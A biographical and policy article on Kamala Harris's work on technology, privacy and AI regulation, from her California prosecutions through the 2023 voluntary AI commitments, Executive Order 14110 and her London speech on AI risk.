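# Kamala Harris: career and work on AI policy

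## Prosecutor and senator: the offices and the technology cases, 2004–2021

Kamala Harris (born 1964) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who was vice president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025. As vice president, she was the most senior public representative of the Biden administration's policy on artificial intelligence. She ran for president in 2024 and lost to Donald Trump.

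Harris became a prosecutor in 1990, when she joined the district attorney's office in Alameda County, across the bay from San Francisco. She moved to the San Francisco office in 1998, and in 2003 she beat her former boss there, Terence Hallinan, in the election for district attorney. She took office in January 2004 and ran unopposed for a second term in 2007. In November 2010 she was narrowly elected attorney general of California; one of the Democrats she defeated in the primary was Chris Kelly, formerly Facebook's chief privacy officer. She took office on 3 January 2011, won re-election in 2014, and served until 3 January 2017, when she joined the US Senate. She had won her Senate seat with 61.6 percent of the vote against a fellow Democrat, Loretta Sanchez. She began and ended her first presidential campaign in 2019. Joe Biden chose her as his running mate in August 2020, and she resigned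 from the Senate on 18 January 2021, two days before the inauguration.

### What each office could do

A district attorney decides whom to charge with crimes under state law in a single county, and has no power to write rules for an industry. A state attorney general has broader authority. California's is elected separately from the governor and can sue companies under consumer and privacy law, prosecute crimes that cross county lines, and sponsor bills in the legislature. A senator writes and votes on federal law and can question witnesses in public, but needs a majority to achieve anything binding. A vice president presides over the Senate and breaks its ties. The rest of the job is largely what the president assigns, and its main tools are meetings, speeches and access.

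During her career, Harris used statutes, executive orders and voluntary promises by companies, starting with the promises. A statute binds everyone it covers, and courts enforce it until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, limited to the powers and money that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it in a day. A company's voluntary promise carries no legal penalty of its own, but a company that breaks a promise it made to its customers may be sued for deceiving them.

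### San Francisco

As a candidate, Harris had complained that Hallinan's office was technologically inept and won too few convictions. She kept a pledge never to seek the death penalty, even after a police officer, Isaac Espinoza, was killed in 2004. That decision lost her the goodwill of the police, and Senator Dianne Feinstein publicly rebuked her. Her best-known program, Back on Track, steered first-time, nonviolent drug offenders into training and work instead of jail. Her campaign against truancy, which threatened parents with prosecution, was much less popular with reformers. In 2010 a judge faulted her office for failing to tell defense lawyers about problems with a technician at the police crime laboratory, and prosecutors dropped hundreds of drug cases. Technology was a small part of the office's work, and the notable case was against Terry Childs, a city network engineer who in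 2008 refused to hand over the passwords to San Francisco's fiber network. A jury convicted him of a computer crime in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to four years.

### The app agreement and the Delta suit

As attorney general, Harris had statewide jurisdiction in a state with a large technology industry, and her office began by building specialist teams. The eCrime Unit started work in August 2011 with 20 attorneys and investigators, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Privacy & Identity Theft* (2012), a collection of its press releases. The rationale was that a gang that copied bank cards in seven counties would otherwise have faced seven separate local prosecutors. In July 2012 Harris added a Privacy Enforcement and Protection Unit to bring civil cases. Bloomberg Law's *California Government Forms New Unit To Prosecute Privacy Crimes, Educate Public* (2012) reports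 that this took the office from three part-time privacy attorneys to six full-time ones. The team was still very small compared with the companies it was meant to police.

The main legal tool was the California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003. It requires the operator of a commercial website or "online service" that collects personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy where people can find it. The operator must follow its policy, but the act sets few other limits on what it does with the data. An operator with no posted policy breaks the law only if it fails to post one within 30 days of a warning. The act lacks an enforcement clause, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *People ex rel. Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (2016), so the state had to sue under a separate unfair competition law, which allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

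The legislature had written all this before app stores existed. Harris considered a mobile app an online service like any other, and her office estimated that most apps had no privacy policy. Pursuing more than 50,000 developers individually was impractical, so in August 2011 she called in the companies that ran the stores. On 22 February 2012 she announced an agreement with Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. Facebook joined in June.

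The signed text, the *Joint Statement of Principles* (2012), is more modest than the announcement. The stores agreed to add an optional field to the app submission form where developers could put a privacy policy or a link to one, and to show it to users before they downloaded the app. They also agreed to let users report apps that broke the law or the store's terms, to have a process for answering those reports, and to meet again within six months. They did not promise to reject apps that left the field blank, and the text states that it creates no legally binding obligations. But once a developer had published a policy, the state could use ordinary false advertising and unfair competition law to prosecute the developer for breaking it.

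Eight months later, in October 2012, the office was still finding popular apps without privacy policies and began sending warnings to up to 100 of them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Privacy & Identity Theft* (2013), a set of releases, records that Harris sued Delta Air Lines on 6 December over Fly Delta, an app that let passengers check in and rebook flights and that collected names, photographs and location. Inside Privacy noted that this was the first enforcement action under the privacy act since it came into force in 2004.

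Delta relied on the federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so it did not need to argue that it had obeyed the state privacy act. A San Francisco judge dismissed the case for good on 9 May 2013, and the Court of Appeal affirmed the dismissal on 25 May 2016. Delta was an unlucky choice of first defendant, since a game studio or a retailer could not have used this defense. Because the case ended on the airline question, no court in the case ruled on whether the privacy act covered apps, as Harris contended.

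Other privacy work by Harris's office drew less attention and was often more successful. Anthem Blue Cross, a health insurer, paid $150,000 and agreed to change its data security after printing Social Security numbers on letters to more than 33,000 members. An inquiry prompted by one parent led GameChanger, a youth sports site, to stop showing the surnames of players under 13. In July 2013 the office published its first report on data breaches, covering 131 incidents that exposed the data of 2.5 million Californians. It calculated that encryption would have protected 1.4 million of them. In 2015 Comcast agreed to a $33 million settlement over allegations that it had published the details of customers who paid for unlisted numbers.

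### Cyber exploitation and the Bollaert case

As California attorney general, Harris did her most distinctive technology work on what the press called "revenge porn". Her office preferred the term "cyber exploitation", which its fact sheet defined as the distribution or publication of intimate photos or videos online without consent. In the cases the office brought, the motive was often money rather than the quarrel between former lovers that the older phrase suggests, and hackers had stolen some of the pictures.

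Kevin Bollaert, a web developer in San Diego, ran two sites. On UGotPosted.com, users anonymously posted nude pictures of other people. The site required each person's full name, age, location and a link to their Facebook profile, and strangers used these details to find the victims and send them a stream of vulgar messages. Bollaert reviewed every submission before it went up and rejected pictures that contained no nudity. When an analyst from the attorney general's office submitted photographs of her cats, they never appeared on the site. Advertising brought in $800 or $900 a month. Bollaert made more from the second site, ChangeMyReputation.com, which offered to take pictures down for a fee, typically $250 to $350. Victims who wrote to UGotPosted.com mostly got no reply, but one who wrote to ChangeMyReputation.com received payment instructions within minutes, and the pictures were removed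 minutes after payment. A state auditor traced $30,147.73 in such fees to Bollaert, according to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Bollaert* (2016).

California had no statute against running a site of this kind. Its first law against people who post such images took effect in October 2013, after the period covered by the charges against Bollaert. Prosecutors instead used existing laws, charging extortion for the fees and identity theft for the postings. California's identity theft statute punishes anyone who willfully obtains another person's identifying information and uses it for "any unlawful purpose". Harris announced Bollaert's arrest on 31 felony counts in December 2013. In February 2015 a jury found him guilty of six counts of extortion and 21 of identity theft, and the judge declared a mistrial on the conspiracy charge and one other count. *Cybercrime & Technology* (2015),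 from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the case as the country's first criminal prosecution of such a site's operator.

On 3 April 2015 Judge David Gill sentenced Bollaert to 18 years. Harris's press release called this a prison sentence, but Gill had ordered Bollaert to serve it in a county jail and to pay $15,000 in restitution and a $10,000 fine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Revenge porn' website operator sentenced to 18 years* (2015). California was then keeping nonviolent offenders in local jails, and in September the defense argued that a local jail offered Bollaert few chances of education or rehabilitation. Gill agreed and split the sentence, so the 18 years often cited in connection with Harris became eight in custody and ten under supervision. According to the ABA Journal's *Revenge porn website operator has his sentence reduced by judge*, the change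 cut Bollaert's minimum time behind bars from nine years to four.

The appeal, decided on 28 June 2016, depended partly on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. A site loses that protection for content it helped to create or develop, even in part. Bollaert argued that former boyfriends had supplied everything and that he had merely hosted it. At his own lawyers' request, the jury had been told that choosing, editing or encouraging posts would not by itself remove a site's protection. The court held that Bollaert had helped to develop the material that invaded the victims' privacy, because he required users to enter the victim's name and location before they could post. The judges borrowed this reasoning from a case about a flat-sharing site that had made its users answer questions about sex and sexual orientation. They also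 found enough evidence that Bollaert had meant to defraud his victims, which removed a separate exemption in state law and would have upheld the identity theft convictions without the Section 230 ruling.

Few people defended Bollaert, but some who welcomed his conviction worried about its legal basis. The court had read "any unlawful purpose" to include civil wrongs, which are normally grounds for a lawsuit. On that reading, using someone's name while invading their privacy becomes a crime, and so might using it while defaming them. Techdirt's *How California's Identity Fraud Law Has Been Interpreted To Criminalize Defamation* (2016) argued that prosecutors tend to push vague statutes to their limits, above all against unsympathetic defendants, and that courts often go along. The court answered that the legislature had deliberately widened the identity theft law in 1998. That settles what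 the statute meant, but it hardly addresses the complaint about how much discretion such a broad law gives prosecutors.

Harris meanwhile sponsored two narrower bills, which took effect on 1 January 2016. One lets the authorities seize and destroy the images. The other allows search warrants in these cases and lets prosecutors bring charges where the victim lives, which matters when the operator is in another state. Casey Meyering, for example, ran a similar site from Oklahoma and charged $250 per removal. He pleaded no contest and received three years in jail in June 2015. According to *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Announces Guilty Plea of Hacker* (2015), Charles Evens coordinated the hacking of more than 300 email accounts. He sold the pictures he found to another such site and also received three years.

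Harris also brought technology companies, victims' advocates and police together in a task force, an approach she repeated as vice president with a White House task force on online harassment. In one of the last cases, in January 2016, her office and the Placer County district attorney announced identity theft charges against Riley Bangerter, whom investigators accused of superimposing pictures of his ex-wife onto pornography and posting the results with her personal details. *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Announces Arraignment of Riley Bangerter* (2016) records a plea of not guilty. The accusation did not involve AI, but people now associate this kind of harm with deepfakes, and Harris used a similar example in her 2023 London speech on AI.

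### Backpage and the limits of Section 230

Harris's case against Backpage tested the same federal legal protection and was much less successful. Backpage.com was a classified advertising site whose adult section carried many ads for prostitution, some of them offering children. On 6 October 2016, a month before the Senate election, Texas authorities arrested Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, on a California warrant. Harris charged Ferrer with pimping, including pimping a minor, and charged the controlling shareholders, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with conspiracy. Backpage's lawyer called the arrest an election-year stunt.

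Prosecutors argued that Backpage lived on the earnings of prostitution because it lived on fees for prostitution advertisements. In December a Sacramento judge, Michael Bowman, threw the charges out, reasoning that users had written the advertisements and that taking money to publish them was what publishers do. He also rejected the argument that Backpage created content of its own by reusing the advertisements on sister sites, and held that any change to the rule was for Congress to make. Unlike Bollaert, whose form had demanded the harmful details, Backpage let its customers write what they liked. Section 230 also has an exception for federal criminal law but at the time had none for state criminal law, which left a state attorney general in a weak position from the start.

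Harris filed new charges on 23 December, days before leaving office, adding money laundering. In August 2017 a second judge again dismissed most of the pimping case but let the laundering counts proceed because they concerned how the defendants had handled money, not what they had published. Ferrer pleaded guilty to state and federal charges in April 2018, the same month federal agents seized the site.

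Congress changed the rule at the same time by passing FOSTA, which Harris voted for as a senator. The law removed the Section 230 shield from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking and allowed some state prosecutions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, objected that sites would delete lawful speech to avoid liability. Sex workers' organizations said that losing online advertising pushed people back onto the street, where they could not screen clients. Harris and the law's other supporters replied that nobody had meant Section 230 to protect a business built on selling people. The objections and the reply can both be true. The first Backpage ruling does show that Harris had charged a crime the courts could not then recognize.

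The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California sued over the state's practice of taking DNA from everyone arrested for a felony, whether or not they were later convicted. Harris's office defended the practice, which voters had approved, and a federal appeals court refused to halt it in 2014.

Other critics thought Harris was too gentle with Silicon Valley. Technology executives were among her donors, she preferred to negotiate agreements with large platforms, and her office did not contest Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 or WhatsApp in 2014. Harris said of the app agreement that government and industry could together solve problems that neither could solve alone, and her office regularly spoke of protecting privacy without stifling innovation. On the mergers, her defenders could add that the Federal Trade Commission, which had the lead role, let both go through. The criticism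 seems stronger on market power than on privacy. Harris could have sued to block the mergers, as any state attorney general can, but she did take companies to court over privacy, with only a handful of lawyers and a statute that required little more than a posted notice.

### The Senate

As a senator, Harris could no longer charge or sue anyone, but she could question executives in public. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before a joint hearing of the Judiciary and Commerce committees about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Facebook had learned of this in 2015 and had not told them. Harris repeatedly asked who had made that decision. Zuckerberg answered that he did not recall a conversation about informing users, and that in retrospect saying nothing had been a mistake. The exchange got wide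 attention but had no legal result. The $5 billion penalty that Facebook accepted in July 2019 came from a Federal Trade Commission investigation that was already under way when he testified.

Harris's first substantial work on AI was a set of letters about facial recognition that she and other members of Congress sent to three federal agencies in September 2018. Earlier that year, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified roughly a third of darker-skinned women, while error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed below one percent. Drawing on findings of this sort, the legislators asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether an employer who used such a tool might break civil rights law, and pressed it to issue guidance. They asked the Federal Trade Commission whether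 selling a biased tool could count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the FBI what it had done to check the accuracy of its own system. The letters did not oblige the agencies to act, and the employment commission opened a formal initiative on AI in hiring only in October 2021.

In November 2017 Harris, the Republican Richard Burr and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the ENOUGH Act, which would have made it a federal crime, with up to five years in prison, to share intimate images of people knowing that they had not consented. The bill extended her California campaign against this practice to federal law. It would also have avoided the obstacle that Section 230 posed to state prosecutors, because Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. The bill never came to a vote. Congress created such a crime only in May 2025, in the Take It Down Act, which also covers images made with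 AI.

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020, when President Trump signed the large spending act that included it. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, led the bill, and Harris and the Republicans Cory Gardner and Rob Portman were original cosponsors in 2018 and again in 2019. The act placed no duties on companies. It set up a center of AI expertise in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, and required the federal personnel office to identify the AI skills the civil service needed. It also gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, 270 days to instruct them on using AI, including how to find and reduce discriminatory effects. The deadline passed in September 2021 without a memorandum. Harris, by then vice president, announced one in March 2024.

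## How AI became part of the vice president's work, 2021–2023

A vice president works on subjects that the president assigns, or that the vice president asks for and the president's staff agree to. In March 2021 Biden asked Harris to work with Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador on reducing irregular migration, and he later added voting rights and broadband access. Her early assignments did not include AI. The one power she could use without Biden was her tie-breaking vote in the Senate, which she cast a record 33 times. In the spring of 2022 she cast tie-breaking votes to put Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar who had studied police use of facial recognition, on the Federal Trade Commission. As a senator, she had questioned the commission and other agencies about that technology.

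### The online harassment task force

Harris's first technology assignment with a clear link to her California cases came on 16 June 2022, when Biden signed a memorandum creating the White House Task Force to Address Online Harassment and Abuse. Harris launched it that afternoon with a round table of survivors and experts, as the White House (2022) had announced. Two staff bodies, the Gender Policy Council and the National Security Council, led the work.

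Harris (2022), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris*, described prosecuting the operator of a cyber exploitation site and argued that the crime was familiar even though the technology was new. The law had changed a little since that case, as a recent renewal of the Violence Against Women Act let victims sue their abusers in federal civil court. Harris also warned of a newer danger, that an abuser could buy a woman's location history from a data broker and use it to report her for an abortion. She did not mention AI. The task force could recommend policies and support grants to train police and prosecutors, but only Congress could create the federal crime she had proposed as a senator.

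### The May meeting and the "AI czar"

AI became part of Harris's work in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The White House had already published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It set out five protections, including safe systems, data privacy and safeguards against discrimination by algorithms, according to *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The blueprint was guidance that companies did not have to follow.

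On 4 May Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Nine senior officials also attended, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients. Biden dropped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", as AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* reported. According to the White House readout (2023), the main message was that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The group discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The executives promised to keep talking.

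In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that the companies had a legal as well as a moral responsibility for safety and that existing law applied to them. She added that she and Biden were ready to support new legislation, and cited the privacy unit she had set up in California as evidence of her experience.

The administration made three announcements the same day, collected in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25. Seven developers, including the four at the meeting, would let thousands of outsiders test their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The Office of Management and Budget would draft rules for the government's own use of AI.

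The "AI czar" label came out of the coverage of that day. A Daily Mail story that the broadcaster Glenn Beck shared said Harris was leading the "containment effort" as "AI czar" with a budget of just $140 million, and compared this with the Space Force's $30 billion. The comparison made no sense, because the $140 million was for university research and Harris did not control it. Breitbart ran a headline saying the White House had named her to the post. Elon Musk replied that someone able to fix their own Wi-Fi router "wouldn't be too much to ask", as *Elon Musk mocks vice president's AI role* recounts. The American Spectator's *Biden Dispatches Harris as AI Cavalry* made the more serious complaint that Arati Prabhakar, the engineer who directed the White House science office, should have chaired the meeting.

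The post of AI czar did not exist. The White House's announcement does not mention one, and even Bhaskar Chakravorti, a Tufts University dean who later used the label as praise, acknowledges in Digital Planet's *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* (2024) that Harris never held the title.

### The July meeting and "two letters"

In June Biden met AI researchers and advocates in San Francisco and told them that Harris would convene civil rights leaders the following month, according to Rev's transcript, *President Biden Participates in a Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*. Harris held the meeting on 12 July with ten guests, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions; Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; and Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the abuse Harris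 had prosecuted in California.

The guests talked about harms that had already happened. Scammers were using AI on older people, a biased algorithm had cost women job interviews, and automated trackers were pushing warehouse workers to skip breaks. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) records that Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public. In theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), participants said the discussion had substance. The meeting produced no new policy, but on the same day Harris broke a Senate tie to advance Kalpana Kotagal's nomination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices discrimination in hiring, including discrimination by software.

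Most people who heard about the meeting knew it for one remark in Harris's opening comments, which the White House streamed live. She told the group that AI was "kind of a fancy thing". "First of all, it's two letters," she continued, explaining that they stood for artificial intelligence and that the subject was really machine learning. The Independent's *Kamala Harris called out for awkward description of AI* reported that the clip had more than 800,000 views and quoted a Twitter user who likened it to Bart Simpson's book report on *Treasure Island*. Fox News called it a "word salad".

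Fox News also printed the sentences that followed, in which Harris made an ordinary and correct point. People teach the machine by feeding it information, so someone who knows what went in can predict something about the decisions that come out. Her question was whether such a decision was "actually legitimate" and reflected the lives of everyone it affected. A hiring program that learns from a company's past choices, for example, may go on rejecting the kinds of people the company used to reject. Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, the account by the reporter covering the event for the press corps, similarly reports that Harris wanted to know what AI systems were learning and was worried about racial bias and misinformation. She explained her point clumsily, to a room where several guests worked on algorithmic bias, and the mockery mostly left that point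 out.

### The voluntary commitments

Nine days later, on 21 July, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made promises about safety. Eight more companies joined in September.

The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm test new models before release for dangers, including their use to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They would share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments, guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to develop watermarks or similar signals for AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises about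 particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover the products people were already using.

The commitments provided for no inspector or penalties, set few deadlines, and let each company judge how much testing was enough. FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* compares them with Harris's 2012 agreement with the app stores. The two are similar, but in California Harris had a privacy statute she could use against developers if persuasion failed, while Congress had passed no comparable law on AI safety. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle have sued a company for deception, but such loose promises would have made the case hard to win. Harris called the commitments "an initial step" in a speech in London that November.

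### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. A company that used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model had to tell the government about the training run, how it was protecting the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. No model known at the time had reached the main threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. It gave the government no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

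The rest of the order mostly assigned work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write safety standards, and the Commerce Department was to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) put the deadlines at 90 days to a year, with safety and security tasks due first. In January 2024, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, convened the White House AI Council, a group of top agency officials, to check progress on the first tasks, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

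Opponents objected most to the computing threshold. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained of "onerous regulations", and JD Vance, then a senator, warned that rules written too early could entrench the largest companies, according to Fortune (2024). That argument has some force against rules with high fixed costs but is weaker here, because a company that could afford a training run that large could also afford to report on it. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI innovation".

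Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended, along with any tasks the agencies had not finished. In 2026 Trump signed his own order, which gives the government 30 days of exclusive access to the most powerful models before release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes that process as voluntary.

### How far Harris led

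"Leading" the administration's AI policy could mean any of several jobs, and different people did them. Harris's supporters and opponents both had reasons to say that she led it, especially once she was running for president.

Harris convened many of the meetings on AI, but others in the administration held them too. Biden met with scientists, executives and advocates, and Harris sent an aide to a meeting that Prabhakar's office held with union leaders in July 2023. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile based partly on interviews with Reed, reports that Biden and Zients had charged him with developing the AI strategy, and that he chaired a meeting of senior officials on AI scheduled for three times a week. The profile lists Prabhakar, the national security adviser and the head of the National Economic Council as regulars, but not Harris.

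Of the administration's AI initiatives, Harris has the strongest claim to have started the voluntary commitments. Zients told the New York Times that they were her idea. Two people with knowledge of White House operations told FedScoop that she had been a leader in securing them, and one added that she had mobilized the White House to get them early and had followed up regularly. Both accounts come from people with an interest in helping her, and FedScoop's sources spoke anonymously during the 2024 campaign. Zients, however, spoke on the record and had attended the May meeting. His claim also fits Politico's account, in which the companies left that meeting with a month to suggest rules and Reed's office then worked with them on the text. Harris could have had the idea and pressed for it while Reed's staff did the drafting, which is probably close to what happened.

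Harris had much less to do with the executive order. Politico credits Reed with leading its creation. The Associated Press reported that Biden reviewed the final version with aides in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70. Commerce and Homeland Security led the work on the national security recommendations, and Barack Obama helped behind the scenes, according to ABC News. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of AI and national security who was the White House's special adviser on AI, also helped shape the policy.

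Harris influenced when the order came out. A White House official told Politico that in June 2023 she asked colleagues for a timeline and urged them to finish as fast as possible (reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off*, 2024). Her aides said that she disliked arriving abroad empty-handed, and the order was ready two days before her speech in London. She spoke before Biden at the signing.

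Chakravorti makes the largest claim for Harris, writing that when one traces American AI policy, "all signs point to Harris". He credits her with helping to frame the executive order and with being the most senior official behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But a vice president outranks everyone in the administration except the president, so her seniority is weak evidence of who did the work. Politico reports that Alondra Nelson, who ran the science office, worked on the blueprint under Reed's guidance. Chakravorti's essay was also partly advice to the Harris campaign, which he thought was failing to use a good story.

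Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was more skeptical. He told FedScoop that Harris probably got the meetings with executives because she already knew people in Silicon Valley, and that her place in the wider AI effort was "not necessarily entirely clear". Knowing the people involved is a good reason to give someone that job, so his first point does not count against her. He was right that her role was unclear, since Biden never formally put her in charge of AI and the staff who wrote the policy answered to Reed.

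## The London speech, the AI Safety Institute and the rules for federal agencies

Harris gave her main speech on AI at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order. She spoke for fifteen minutes to about 250 guests from companies, universities and campaign groups, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). The British government was opening its AI Safety Summit about 50 miles away at Bletchley Park. The summit concentrated on the most advanced models and the catastrophes they might cause, but Harris wanted a broader agenda.

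### The full spectrum of risk

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted the summit's premise that AI might enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale or help someone make a biological weapon that endangered millions, and agreed that such threats demanded global action. She then described harms that were already happening: a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, much as the men in Harris's California cases had used real ones, and a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each harm was not existential for the person or family affected, and whether disinformation was not existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to those facing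 individuals.

A White House official told reporters that the speech was a response to people who wanted governments to put an "overriding focus" on catastrophe. The official said Harris usually asked them, "existential to whom?"

The word "existential" changes meaning during the speech. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, used it to mean an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Losing a health plan is existential only in the sense that it may ruin one person's life. Harris partly acknowledged this shift by saying that such threats "feel" existential. Her examples cannot show that the two kinds of harm are equally grave, since extinction would kill the man with the health plan along with everyone else and leave nobody to repair the harm. But she did not need them to be equal,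 because governments have reason to prevent harms such as wrongful imprisonment whether or not they are called existential.

Her account of catastrophe was also narrow. Both of her examples involved people using AI as a weapon, and she did not mention that an AI system might act outside human control, a risk included in the declaration that the United States and 27 other countries signed at Bletchley.

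People already disagreed about whether a broad definition of safety helps or hurts. In a public statement in March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors had argued that talk of hypothetical future AI distracts from the damage companies are doing with the systems they sell now, and that regulators should hold those companies to account. Harris's broad definition has practical support, because testing before release, keeping records of failures and giving someone the authority to switch a system off help against both present and future harms. A government that cannot check a benefits algorithm is also unlikely to manage the risks of more complex systems.

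On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, began calling his subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought broader use had made the older names unclear. If "safety" covers everything from mortgage bias to extinction, an official can claim to be working on it while doing only the easier parts. Present harms also have victims who can complain and sue, unlike a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and Harris pointed out that existing consumer and privacy laws already applied to AI companies.

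How much this matters depends on whether the two kinds of work use the same people and money. In Washington they mostly did not, because one office was to test advanced models and another was to write rules for agencies that used AI to make decisions about people. They did compete for leaders' attention at a two-day summit, and Harris did not explain in her speech which should take priority when both could not be done in full.

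Harris was blunter about the companies, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers, their communities and democracy. She asked Congress for legislation and again called the choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation a "false choice." That is true of some rules, such as a test that catches a defective product before it ruins its maker's reputation. Other rules do slow products down or favor large firms, and the phrase does not distinguish between the two kinds. Congress has not passed the general AI safety law she wanted. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact but did not explain how the government would monitor it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC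 News.

### At Bletchley Park

Harris joined the summit on its second day and was the last leader to arrive. Green (2023) recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* that she ignored a reporter's shouted question about whether AI would "exterminate us". She took part in one session with other leaders and a second that also included executives and civil society groups. White House officials said she would use the first to press for action on the full range of AI risks, including discriminatory algorithms used by lenders, doctors and landlords. They said she would argue in the second that discussions of AI's future should not sideline workers, civil rights advocates, researchers or the communities affected.

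She reasoned that such groups hold governments and companies to account and know things about who is vulnerable that ministers and engineers may miss. Afterwards, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) said it was an American priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table". Civil society did not get an equal voice at the summit, where the leaders met first without the groups. More than 100 unions, campaigners and experts had complained in an open letter that week that the summit marginalized the people most affected by AI. Harris could fairly claim to have argued their case. When a reporter asked what could be done about AI disinformation before the 2024 elections, she said the administration would do everything it could, but named no measure. Most of the other questions were about the war in Gaza.

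Some of the coverage suggested that Washington had upstaged its host. Politico's headline described Harris as seizing the agenda as the summit opened, and she announced an American safety institute less than a week after Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced a British one. Sunak showed no annoyance in public. He told Harris at Downing Street that she was "a leader on this topic" and that her speech had been "incredibly significant", Bilbassy-Charters reported, and he praised the American initiatives again the next day, though a host would say this on camera whatever his officials thought. Britain had good reason to want an American partner, since most of the leading developers were American companies. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would test models together.

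### The military declaration, the funders and the smaller measures

The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists several announcements that Harris brought with her, including one on military AI. The United States had issued a declaration of principles on its own in February 2023, and Harris announced that 30 countries had now joined it. They agreed to keep military AI within the laws of war, train the people who use it, build in safeguards, and put systems through testing and legal review. Each country's armed forces were to carry this out, with no inspections. The signatories included France, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China, Russia, India or Israel. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. It gave allies a common standard but did little to restrain the militaries that worried them most.

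Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, said they had committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest. The work covered democracy and rights, workers, transparency, useful innovation and international rules. Harris had asked the foundations to act, but the money was private, so she could not direct it and a later president could not cancel it. In October 2025, several of the foundations joined Humanity AI, a $500 million program.

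The remaining items were mostly plans. The White House would hold an online contest to build software that detects robocalls made with cloned voices. It called on other countries to support standards for labeling genuine government content and AI-generated material. The State Department would work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries, on a pledge about governments' own use of AI. The Federal Communications Commission took a firmer step on robocalls in February 2024, when it ruled that calls using AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent. The ruling came shortly after voters in New Hampshire received robocalls that imitated Biden's voice.

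### The AI Safety Institute

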